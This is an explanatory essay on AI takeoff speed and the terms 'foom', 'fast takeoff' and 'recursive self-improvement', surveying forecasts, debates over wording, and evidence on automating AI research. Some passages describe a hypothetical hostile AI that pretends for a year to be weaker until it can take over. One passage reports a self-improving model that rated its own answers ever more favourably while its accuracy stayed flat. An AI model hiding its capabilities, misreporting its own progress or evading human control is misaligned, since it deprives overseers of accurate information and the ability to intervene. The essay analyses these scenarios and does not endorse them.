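Skeptics probably also helped make the sudden version familiar. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, many in the field said it was wildly implausible that an AI would improve itself until it could "explode from some hacker's basement" and seize control of the world with no warning. If anything like that were going to happen, they expected many warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Aaronson thinks even the most conservative academic computer scientists would gladly have agreed at the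 time.

If that is right, these skeptics knew and rejected the version in which takeoff is sudden. Anyone who heard about superintelligence from them would have learned that version too, along with reasons to dismiss it.

Aaronson is describing attitudes around 2006, two years before the earliest known use of "FOOM" and eight years before Bostrom's book. The term and the book therefore can't have created the image of a sudden explosion, though they gave it a name and a timescale. Vinge's hundred-hour takeoff, from 2005, and science fiction, which Aaronson mentions, are likelier sources.

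But this is one person's memory of conversations from two decades ago, and it mostly concerns the lack of warning. An AI that improved itself unnoticed in a basement for eight months would also surprise the world. The recollection is therefore better evidence that people imagined a takeoff without warning than that they imagined one lasting a single night.

Aaronson now believes that the singularity "has already started", and that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. But he changed his mind because of the warning signs that the skeptics had asked for. The first he cites is AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go a decade ago, and the most recent is that month's AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A decade of increasingly obvious signs is very different from an explosion without warning, though these signs don't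 show how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take.

### What a fast takeoff means in 2026

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the clearest recent account of the competing views. Cotra thinks "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, so she measures takeoff by its effects on physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that sometime in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past two decades, the fields would make in each calendar year after that.

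On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes "unfathomably superhuman" within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but afterward the AI would need only "months or weeks or *days*" to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft.

The slow view also includes a feedback loop, but it requires automating everything that goes into making AI, including physical work as well as software. That takes longer, and some effects on physical technology appear before AI can do all of the scientists' work. Even so, the world becomes unrecognizable within "a matter of years". On the third view, there is no takeoff, and automating science only speeds it up modestly or keeps it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could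 cause a catastrophe hold this third view, even if they expect AGI soon.

Cotra's fast view still includes a stage measured in days, but it comes later than Bostrom's. Bostrom meant the rise from human level to superintelligence, whereas Cotra means the stage after months of self-improvement, when a superintelligence is already working on physical technology. An article's claim that AI could change the world in days might therefore be true of this later stage but not of the takeoff as a whole.

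*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, gives a similar range. It forecasts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development "into years or months". The September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others also refers to months. The table lists these durations alongside the earlier ones.

| Author | Year | Starting point | End point | Duration |
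| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 1 December | 2008 | "Some point" in AI development | AI far smarter than anything else | "Weeks or hours" |
| Yudkowsky, 11 December | 2008 | AI can keep improving itself strongly | AI near the limits of its hardware | A week is possible, and two years would be enough for the argument |
| Bostrom, fast takeoff | 2014 | Roughly human-level AI | Far beyond all of humanity combined | Minutes, hours or days |
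| Astral Codex Ten, on Yudkowsky's view | 2022 | Varies | "Unimaginably superintelligent" AI | A few hours to a few years |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year (best guess) |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | AI can replace human researchers | Decades' worth of progress | Years or months |
| Lifland | 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance within one year, 60% within three |
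| Cotra, fast view | 2026 | AI research fully automated | "Unfathomably superhuman" AI | Months |
| Cotra, slow view | 2026 | Scientific thinking fully automated | A world transformed by new technology | "A matter of years" |

The durations aren't strictly comparable, because their starting and end points differ and the Forethought figure is about the pace of progress, but the change is large. In 2008 and 2014, a literal night was within the normal meaning of the words. None of the entries since 2023 puts its main estimate at hours or days, although "less than a year" doesn't rule them out. An article that reports a forecast of a three-month takeoff as one night is wrong by a factor of about ninety.

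Both of Cotra's takeoffs, the fast one of months and the slow one of years, would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. A reader who learned the terms from *Superintelligence* would take "fast takeoff" in a forecast today to mean days, which is much too short, and "slow takeoff" to mean decades, which is much too long.

### Whether anyone revised the claim

It is hard to find a point at which someone announced a longer estimate. Yudkowsky presented the two-year figure he gave on 11 December as what his argument required, rather than as a correction of "weeks or hours", and his later examples were still measured in hours. Most of the longer forecasts came from other people, who had no earlier forecast of "overnight" to withdraw.

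Scott Alexander has described fast takeoff on different timescales. In an early essay about OpenAI, he illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. That takeoff lasts a month and starts far below the human level. In Astral Codex Ten in 2022, he summarized Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate as expecting anything from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". The summary is fair to the post of 11 December, but the phrase "weeks or hours rather than years" had ruled out a takeoff lasting years.

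Cotra calls the version that takes months "a classic 'fast takeoff' view". She credits Bostrom in a footnote with defining takeoff as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but doesn't mention in the main text that fast takeoffs in Bostrom's book were over in days. Cotra openly changes what she measures and explains why. A newcomer could still think that "fast" had always meant months, and so might suppose that journalists invented "overnight".

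Some of the lengthening may come from measuring takeoff from a weaker AGI, which Cotra thinks is especially common among people who expect AGI within a year or two. Suppose AI can do an average professional's office work in January 2028, can write its own textbooks on AI theory in October 2030, and is vastly superhuman a month later. Someone who calls the 2028 system AGI would say takeoff took almost three years. Yudkowsky, who expected the real FOOM at about the time an AI could do AI theory, would say it took a month.

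A weaker meaning of AGI can't explain the whole change. Cotra's fast view starts at a demanding milestone, when AI has fully automated AI research, and still allows months for the rest of the takeoff. Davidson also sets a high standard for AGI. Measured from similar starting points, these durations are longer than Bostrom's minutes, hours or days, so the meaning of "fast" has changed too. The popular reading is out of date, and forecasters have done little to tell readers about the new meaning.

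### When "overnight" is a figure of speech

Writers who say "overnight" may not mean a length of time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it does, its sales go from almost nothing to millions of units "overnight". The word conveys that a missing piece suddenly made years of earlier work useful, not that the orders came in during a single night.

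In the same essay, Alexander calls the change from chimpanzees to humans "near-instant", though it took about seven million years. It seems sudden only next to the 500 million years of evolution he compares it with. He scales this to the history of AI research, which he dates from 1955. Seven million years is 1.4% of 500 million, and 1.4% of the 67 years from 1955 to 2022 is about one year. He calls this a "very very unlikely and forced comparison", but it shows that "near-instant" can describe a takeoff that lasts a year.

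A takeoff can also look as if it happened overnight because nobody saw the earlier part. Alexander gives the example of a hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, so it pretends for a year to be weaker than it is. A graph of what the public can observe would show little change until the last day. A reporter who wrote that superintelligence had appeared overnight would be describing that graph correctly, even though the AI had taken a year to reach that level.

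Whether an article uses "overnight" literally depends on the context. Bostrom gives a starting point and an end point for his "minutes, hours or days", so a reporter who uses "overnight" to explain it is giving a literal duration. Naam wrote of a surge to superintelligence in "a year, months, or even days". Only "days" is close to overnight, so a headline that used the word would present the extreme case as the typical one. If an article gives no start, no end and no unit of time, "overnight" may mean only that most people would be surprised.

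The loose use is harmful mainly if people could do more in several months than in one night. If the company running the AI noticed it one month into a six-month takeoff, it would have five months to stop the next training run, warn a government or test the system. In a one-night takeoff it could probably do none of these. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* believed that even a six-month takeoff would leave people unable to react, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control. Hanson's reply about the two-year FOOM assumed that the AI might become visible halfway through.

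## The view that the terms themselves cause the confusion

A forecast can mislead even when a reporter quotes it exactly, if its words already mean something else to readers. In ordinary English, "fast" can describe how quickly something moves or how soon it arrives. People say a pizza will get here faster if they order it now, even though the driver won't go any quicker. Someone who hears "fast takeoff" and concludes that AI is coming soon is relying on an ordinary meaning of "fast".

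People inside the field have made the same mistake. In the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) admitted to having long thought that "slow takeoff" meant a later arrival. Paul Christiano, who Raemon believed had popularized the term, happened to expect both a later arrival and a smoother takeoff, so listening to him wouldn't have cleared up the mistake.

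Raemon complained that people were using "slow" to mean "smooth", although a smooth takeoff might well reach superintelligence earlier than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI to help build AI throughout, rather than mostly near the end. Raemon expected policymakers new to the subject to think "slow" meant that AI was a long way off, and offered to bet money that this misreading would have serious consequences.

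Some readers of the post didn't see the problem. One compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight arrives later, but calling it slower would be odd. Someone replied that whether the wording is confusing depends on the question. If a friend asks how soon you can be in New York and you say the fastest flight gets in at 5 p.m. and the slowest at 2 p.m., your friend will be confused.

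The next reply accepted this, but gave an example in which the length of the journey is what counts. Someone taking an ice cream cake to a party doesn't want it to melt, so they could reasonably call the train faster than the car, even if the car would arrive at 2 p.m. and the train at 5 p.m. The writer thought takeoff speed was more like this case, but agreed that if people are already discussing dates and someone mentions a fast takeoff, the others could easily take "fast" to mean "soon".

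The word "foom" seems most likely to mislead people who already have dates in mind, and press coverage often gets readers thinking about dates. The headline in *Der Spiegel* (2026), for example, was a question about whether AI would "soon" go "foom".

### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

The usage that annoyed Raemon goes back to Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Cunningham (2026) quotes the essay's test for a slow takeoff in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

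If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 23 years | 3%, Christiano's figure for normal growth |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy grows about six times as fast as usual for four years, and then faster still. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Cunningham also quotes, defined an economic "Singularity" in 2021 as growth of more than 20% a year. The growth rate during those four years of Christiano's slow takeoff is thus within about a percentage point of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. AI Impacts gives Christiano's test right after Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

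Christiano headed one section of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress" because, in one sense, a slow takeoff changes the world earlier. Suppose output first doubles within a single year in 2040, whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the economy might grow at 3% a year until the end of 2039. In a slow one, it has to double before 2040, so AI must already have had large effects by then.

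In a 2021 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". The date when superintelligence becomes possible depends on how AI's abilities grow, which is what the two sides disagree about. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. Yudkowsky thought the correct graph would show the slow takeoff starting a bit before the fast one peaks, and peaking later.

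The table uses invented dates to compare the two arguments. World output is 100 at the end of 2035 and grows by 3% a year until a doubling begins.

| Takeoff | Four-year doubling | First one-year doubling | Output, end of 2039 | Output, end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | None | 2040 | 113 | 225 |
| Slow, with the same end date | 2036 to 2039 | 2040 | 200 | 400 |
| Slow, with a later end date | 2039 to 2042 | 2043 | 130 | 155 |

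With the same end date, the slow takeoff is well ahead in both years. With the later end date, it is slightly ahead at the end of 2039 and far behind a year later. So Christiano's heading is correct if the end date stays the same, but he and Yudkowsky didn't agree on that date.

Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of a fast takeoff, in which economic growth accelerates from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until AI killed everyone within seconds, so economic statistics would never show a takeoff.

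Economic output can also make steady progress in AI look sudden. The online essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. AI's part grows faster but starts out so small that it hardly affects the total until late. If it begins as 0.1% of the economy and quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%, total growth is 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 7% in the third, 19% in the fourth and 58% in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, and output rises by only 67% over the four years before it. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although AI's part grew at the same rate throughout.

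Defining a fast takeoff as the negation of a slow one also covers too much. If output grew by 3% a year forever, it would never double in four years, so taken literally, even a future with no takeoff would count as a fast one. Christiano obviously didn't mean that, but his informal description also combined several ideas. He contrasted a breakthrough "within a small group" with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. "Fast" and "slow" therefore also referred to how sharp the change would be, and partly to how local.

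### "Foom", "self-improvement" and "superintelligence"

Few people outside the field can guess what "foom" means, though nobody will confuse it with an everyday word. Critics have complained that it is a cute in-group nickname, and their complaint is supported by Markus Ramikin, who asked in 2011 what the letters stood for.

One defender replied with a list of silly names that people came to take seriously. "Brexit" started as a joking variation on "Grexit", a word for Greece leaving the euro. "YIMBY", for "yes in my backyard", is a joke about an earlier joke, but the movement has built a coalition and got policies enacted. Investors buy "junk bonds", and founders are proud to run "unicorns". *Der Spiegel*'s headline is some evidence that "foom" can spread too.

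An odd name can become familiar, but people also have to understand it. "Brexit" contains the word "exit", and the "junk" in "junk bond" signals poor quality. "Foom" suggests an explosion but doesn't indicate that AI is involved or how long the explosion takes. Readers have to rely on other people's explanations, and CNET's glossary explained the term as the idea that it might already be too late to save humanity.

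More ordinary terms can also mislead. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* jokes that "recursive self-improvement" sounds like something from a self-help book. It also points out that "superintelligence", read literally, fits systems that already exist. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, and ChatGPT has read more than any person could. Someone who understands the word this way will think superintelligence has already arrived, so a forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence will make no sense to them.

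The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is also confusing, and Salvaggio asks what exactly it refers to. The word suggests one program rewriting itself, but at AI companies, people still use one model to help build the next.

### Smooth or sharp, soon or late

Raemon mainly proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", though "soft" and "hard" would also do. Raemon found "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable but thought they had too many syllables to catch on. Three years earlier, Raemon had tried to write the same post, couldn't decide between smooth/sharp and hard/soft, and never published it. This time Raemon left the choice to a poll, which grew to nine pairs of words. One commenter said that anyone trying to change the vocabulary should have settled on an option first.

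"Smooth" also doesn't specify how long the takeoff lasts. In one commenter's example, superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations to train, and the first AI that transforms the world takes 3 × 10³³. Both need so much computation that they arrive late. But if the largest training runs grow a little more than threefold a year, superintelligence comes only a year after the earlier system, so the takeoff is late, smooth and short. Another commenter objected that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" still sound as if ordinary people would have time to notice and react, which a one-year takeoff might not allow.

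"Short takeoff" and "long takeoff" would describe the duration directly, but they sound too much like "short timelines" and "long timelines". A later reviewer of Raemon's post suggested combining "rapid" or "gradual" takeoff with "soon" or "late" onset. In these terms, Cleo, who expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence three weeks later, expects a rapid takeoff with a late onset. This wording is clear but long, and the reviewer noted that a phrase has to be very short to spread.

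Adding even one adjective to a term can require guessing what the speaker meant. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a view like Sam Altman's. Altman usually says only "slow takeoff", but the essay uses "slow, continuous takeoff" throughout because its two writers thought he probably meant this.

### Numbers instead of adjectives

Another commenter on Raemon's post wanted to drop the paired words because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them.

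In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson assumed that AGI arrives by 2100 and gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to 100% in under three years. For tasks in AI research, he put the chance at only about 30%.

The numbers are much more informative than "fast", but only to people who read the definitions. If one newspaper reported the 50% and another the 30%, and neither explained what Davidson was counting, readers would think that Davidson had changed his mind or that one of the newspapers had made a mistake. The start and end of the period being measured can also be hard to identify. The commenter who proposed this method most wanted to know the time between senior officials "waking up" to AGI and AI becoming able to take over the world, and admitted that both points were fairly vague.

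A forecaster can also say how many years of progress, at the old pace, fit into one calendar year. Cotra's essay does this for physical technology. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate for Anthropic in this form, writing that its benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes the same finding as a rate of progress that has "roughly doubled". Both versions are easy to understand, and neither would lead a reader to think AI had just arrived or would appear overnight.

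How long a takeoff lasts depends on how far superintelligence is beyond AGI, as well as on the pace of progress. If the distance is ten years of progress at the old pace, the takeoff lasts five years at twice that pace and one year at ten times that pace. If the distance is two years, twice the old pace covers it in one year. Readers also need to know which year's pace is the baseline. Suppose that progress doubles in speed every year after 2025. Measured at the 2025 pace, AI makes two years of progress in 2026, four in 2027 and eight in 2028. Measured at the previous year's pace, it makes two years of progress every year, so a reporter who kept updating the baseline would miss the acceleration.

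### "Time until what?"

Mowshowitz asks "Time until what?" whenever someone gives a timeline. His possible endpoints include AI taking over AI research, with people no longer involved, and a visible AI takeover. These could come at very different times. The question helps distinguish recent forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. That same month, Patel gave 2030 as his date for AI that matches the best experts. Both could appear in a headline as a date for "superintelligence".

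The three-word question covers the end of the interval but not the start, so the answer may not include a takeoff speed. Mowshowitz writes that a superhuman AI researcher would "quickly" lead to AI that outdoes top experts at everything, but he doesn't say how quickly. Some endpoints would also be hard to recognize at the time. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so nobody may notice when they pass the point of no return.

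He links to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who makes a similar point that recursive self-improvement isn't a single moment. Mowshowitz agrees that it won't begin at a precise time, such as 8:52 on a Tuesday morning, but he thinks it is useful to talk about the point at which it has "clearly begun in earnest", when people are increasingly out of the loop and each advance speeds up the next. Piper's description is more accurate, but it leaves journalists without an event to report. A government that wants a rule to apply once self-improvement has started would also need to choose a threshold.

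Jack Clark of Anthropic instead divides the term in two. In Clark's "maximalist" version, an AI can design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies become more and more productive, and the gains build on one another. This distinction would settle most of the apparent disagreement between Thickstun, who told *Fortune* that self-improvement had been going on for years, and Axios, which reported that it wasn't here yet. But the word "prosaic" makes the second version sound unimportant, when compounding gains could change the world before any AI works entirely alone.

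Cotra has proposed more exact milestones, which Cunningham quotes. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI can just barely keep it going without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. The definitions are clear, but no company is likely to stop all its researchers from working to test which milestone it has reached.

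Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, also wrote about the naming of RSI in a post that Mowshowitz discussed on 18 November 2026. In February, Ball had used the term for something close to Clark's prosaic version. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes American AI companies automating large parts of their research and engineering. Within a year or two, each company's effective workforce would grow from several thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is a staffing change that takes months or years, which would be hard to mistake for an overnight event. But a hundred times as many workers won't necessarily make research a hundred times as fast, so readers can't infer how long a takeoff would last from the size of the workforce.

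Any replacement also has to compete with words people already know. Cunningham compared the terms in 28 publications from 1965 to 2026 and found that most appeared only once. Other writers adopted a few, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", but even these have several meanings. For Hanson in 2008, a singularity could mean a world economy that doubles in a week to a month, far faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year. A better definition of an old word may therefore be more likely to succeed than a new word, but readers would still have to find out which definition a writer was using.

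### What readers actually understand

No published experiment seems to have tested what general readers understand by "fast takeoff", "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement", or whether different words would change their beliefs. The evidence that the terms cause confusion comes mostly from people who discuss AI online, and they disagree about what the words naturally mean. Raemon took "slow" to mean "late". The later reviewer took "fast" to describe the steepness of the curve, as forecasters intend, and some commenters were surprised that anyone mixed up the two meanings. These disagreements show that the words are ambiguous, but not how many newspaper readers misunderstand them.

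The closest thing to a test of wording is the 2023 survey of AI academics. Its median dates for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the automation of every occupation were 69 years apart. Because the two descriptions are so similar, the gap suggests that wording can greatly affect even experts' answers. But the survey didn't test words for a takeoff, and its respondents weren't general readers. Some of the gap may also reflect a real difference between what machines can do and which jobs people will let them do.

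Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could write a short article that gives no arrival date for AGI and randomly assign people to read a version in which experts expect either "a fast takeoff" or "a takeoff lasting several months". They would then ask both groups when, according to the article, AGI will arrive and how long it will take to reach superintelligence. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second wrongly answered that the article predicted AGI within five years, about 300 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

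Such an experiment would also help separate this explanation from the one that blames reporters. If an accurate article still made people expect AI sooner when it used the word "fast", better reporting alone wouldn't solve the problem. But wording can't explain every error. Inc's story that the world would end in April 2027 gave a wrong date, which would have misled readers even if nobody had ever used the word "takeoff".

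## The view that "explosion" overstates what automation is doing

Even people who know what "intelligence explosion" means can get the wrong idea when they hear it applied to ordinary automation. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centers on an event in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously". Yet the figures AI companies publish mostly measure how much of their own work they have handed to AI. On this view, people expect superintelligence overnight because they hear a gradual change in research work named after its most dramatic possible outcome.

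Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued along these lines in a September 2026 note on the Substack account aisnakeoil. He was responding to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing power. The first made headlines, including Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Narayanan welcomed the data but thought people were reading far too much into them because they treated six different things as one.

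### From delegation to explosion

The table applies Narayanan's six terms to an invented example, a company that wants better text for training its models.

| Term | What it would mean in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Task delegation | A researcher asks an agent for a program that filters out bad text, then checks and corrects it |
| Task automation | Agents write these programs well enough that nobody has to check them |
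| Process automation | AI decides what is wrong with the text, designs filters, tests them and picks one |
| Faster progress | The company's models improve more in a year than they used to |
| Recursive self-improvement | Models trained on the filtered text are better at designing the next filter |
| Intelligence explosion | Each round comes faster than the last, until AI far exceeds people |

Many of the published figures measure how much work people delegate to AI. Huxiu reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday a person put in. But an agent can run for three days without producing anything useful. To show that AI has automated a task, a company would have to report how often people use the results unchanged and how long they spend checking them. Narayanan pointed out that level 5, the highest level on Anthropic's chart, was still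 at 0%. That level seems to mean that AI does a task with full autonomy.

Automating a process also means automating the decisions between tasks. In an Anthropic experiment that Huxiu describes, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to make an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, behave more safely. After about 60 hours, it had found a method that needed only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version's score close to that of the finished Opus 4.8. The AI handled much of the research process, but it was working toward a score on predetermined tests. Stronger evidence would come from projects in which AI also chose the question and decided when to abandon an idea, and outside experts judged the result.

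Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Even a little of this work matters. If AI can do each step of a 20-step project unaided 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it will finish the whole project unaided only about 36% of the time.

Narayanan gives software engineering as his example of automation without much faster progress. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models will tend to have similar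 ideas.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) draw a skeptical conclusion from arithmetic like that in Davidson's report. If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other half at their old speed, the whole project runs slightly less than twice as fast.

Showing that automation is speeding up AI progress requires evidence that models are improving faster and a reason to think AI caused the change. There is now some evidence of this. In its November estimate, METR attributes most of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. There is also disagreement about how much AI assistance is needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress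 would take about ten times as much uplift as it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the required uplift in that estimate at roughly a 40-fold acceleration of labor, and guessed that a fivefold acceleration would be enough.

Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved AI is better at making improvements. A company could speed up progress without this, by buying more chips or running the same AI research assistant for longer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" to check whether the improving AI has become better at its job. Researchers give an earlier and a later version of it the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems the two versions produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four made this comparison.

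Without such a test, a loop can appear to be working when it isn't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a model that judged its own answers more and more favorably while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics project, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task those skills were meant for.

To show an explosion, researchers would also have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the gains kept growing, after counting all the costs. A single swap test wouldn't answer Hanson's objection that later improvements may be much harder to find. Computing power could also run short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections, because testing new algorithms requires large experiments.

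### What the chain leaves open

Narayanan's distinctions are correct, but they don't show how likely each step is to lead to the next. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of doing so, delegation would lead to an explosion about 17% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure would be 77%. Narayanan argues that the chances are low, mostly by analogy with software engineering, and he admits that the precedent "is no guarantee".

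Events also don't have to happen in the order he describes. Anthropic seems to have progressed faster while Claude led only about a quarter of the research, which is far from full automation.

Narayanan does see a risk in the later steps. He thinks people should stay involved at enough points to keep control, and that they could lose it with "full RSI". He would rather see governments regulate that kind of closed loop than limit computing power. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today". Anthropic similarly wrote in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet". Both companies agree with Narayanan about the present but disagree with him about what is likely to come next.

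### What the "self" is

In November, Salvaggio made a related argument about the word "self". Much of the recent progress in code and mathematics comes from a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real, but doesn't think they show that models are getting better at the other things AI research requires.

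Today's AI agents are usually copies of the same trained model. If they learn only from one another's output, Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same few ideas, much as a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker produces a howl. They need a fresh signal, and someone or something has to change it when it stops being useful. People currently do much of this work, so human researchers are part of the "self" that is improving.

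Salvaggio borrows the idea of a signal from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. It separates "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves as measured by a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the way it improves. Nearly all of the papers are about the bounded kind, and people usually still audit the results. The field has even retreated a little from autonomy. Earlier experiments found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse when they try, so newer systems rely on outside checks such as test suites and proof checkers.

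The survey supports Salvaggio's claim that most published "self-improvement" is narrower than it sounds. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which may not publish their most advanced work.

### Two research questions in six days

Salvaggio relies most on an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so that agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character.

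Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for one.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other failed to build the detector after trying a few ways, then argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer compared to a "proof by example". Both finished with more than half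 of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This doesn't quite fit Salvaggio's comparison with a microphone, because the agents received useful outside feedback but couldn't work out how to use it. Kirgis and colleagues note that if an AI reviewer could reliably recognize good research, companies could use it to train better research agents quickly. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether this reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected anything.

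Salvaggio wrote that the models "failed spectacularly" at everything beyond the engineering, but the graders were less harsh. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. The engineering was also a surprise, because before the experiment nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

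Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The core team, which includes Narayanan, says it is known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, so the experiment is not independent support for his chain. In his September note, he set its results aside because agents might soon overcome these weaknesses. When the team repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw similar failures, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

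Companies have since released stronger models. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. That suggests people still have to check what the newest models produce, though it doesn't show how these models would do on the two NeurIPS questions.

### Patel's answers to objections

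A week after Salvaggio's article, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered critics of the essay that forecast superintelligence by 2030. One critic, who used AI every day at work and wasn't seeing anything like this, had asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved doing the same. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel thinks AI only has to become very good at AI research, because better research then produces AI that is better at everything else. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

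Cindy Wu raised an objection similar to Salvaggio's. An AI can improve a score only after someone has defined one, and Wu thinks turning vague goals into scores that an AI can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that AI research already has good scores. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it solves. Methods that raise one score also tend to help elsewhere. For example, the transformer was originally designed for translation, and today's language models are built on it.

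Patel also had new evidence about training data, which Wu had called the hard part. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, Patel's team compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to be able to do them too.

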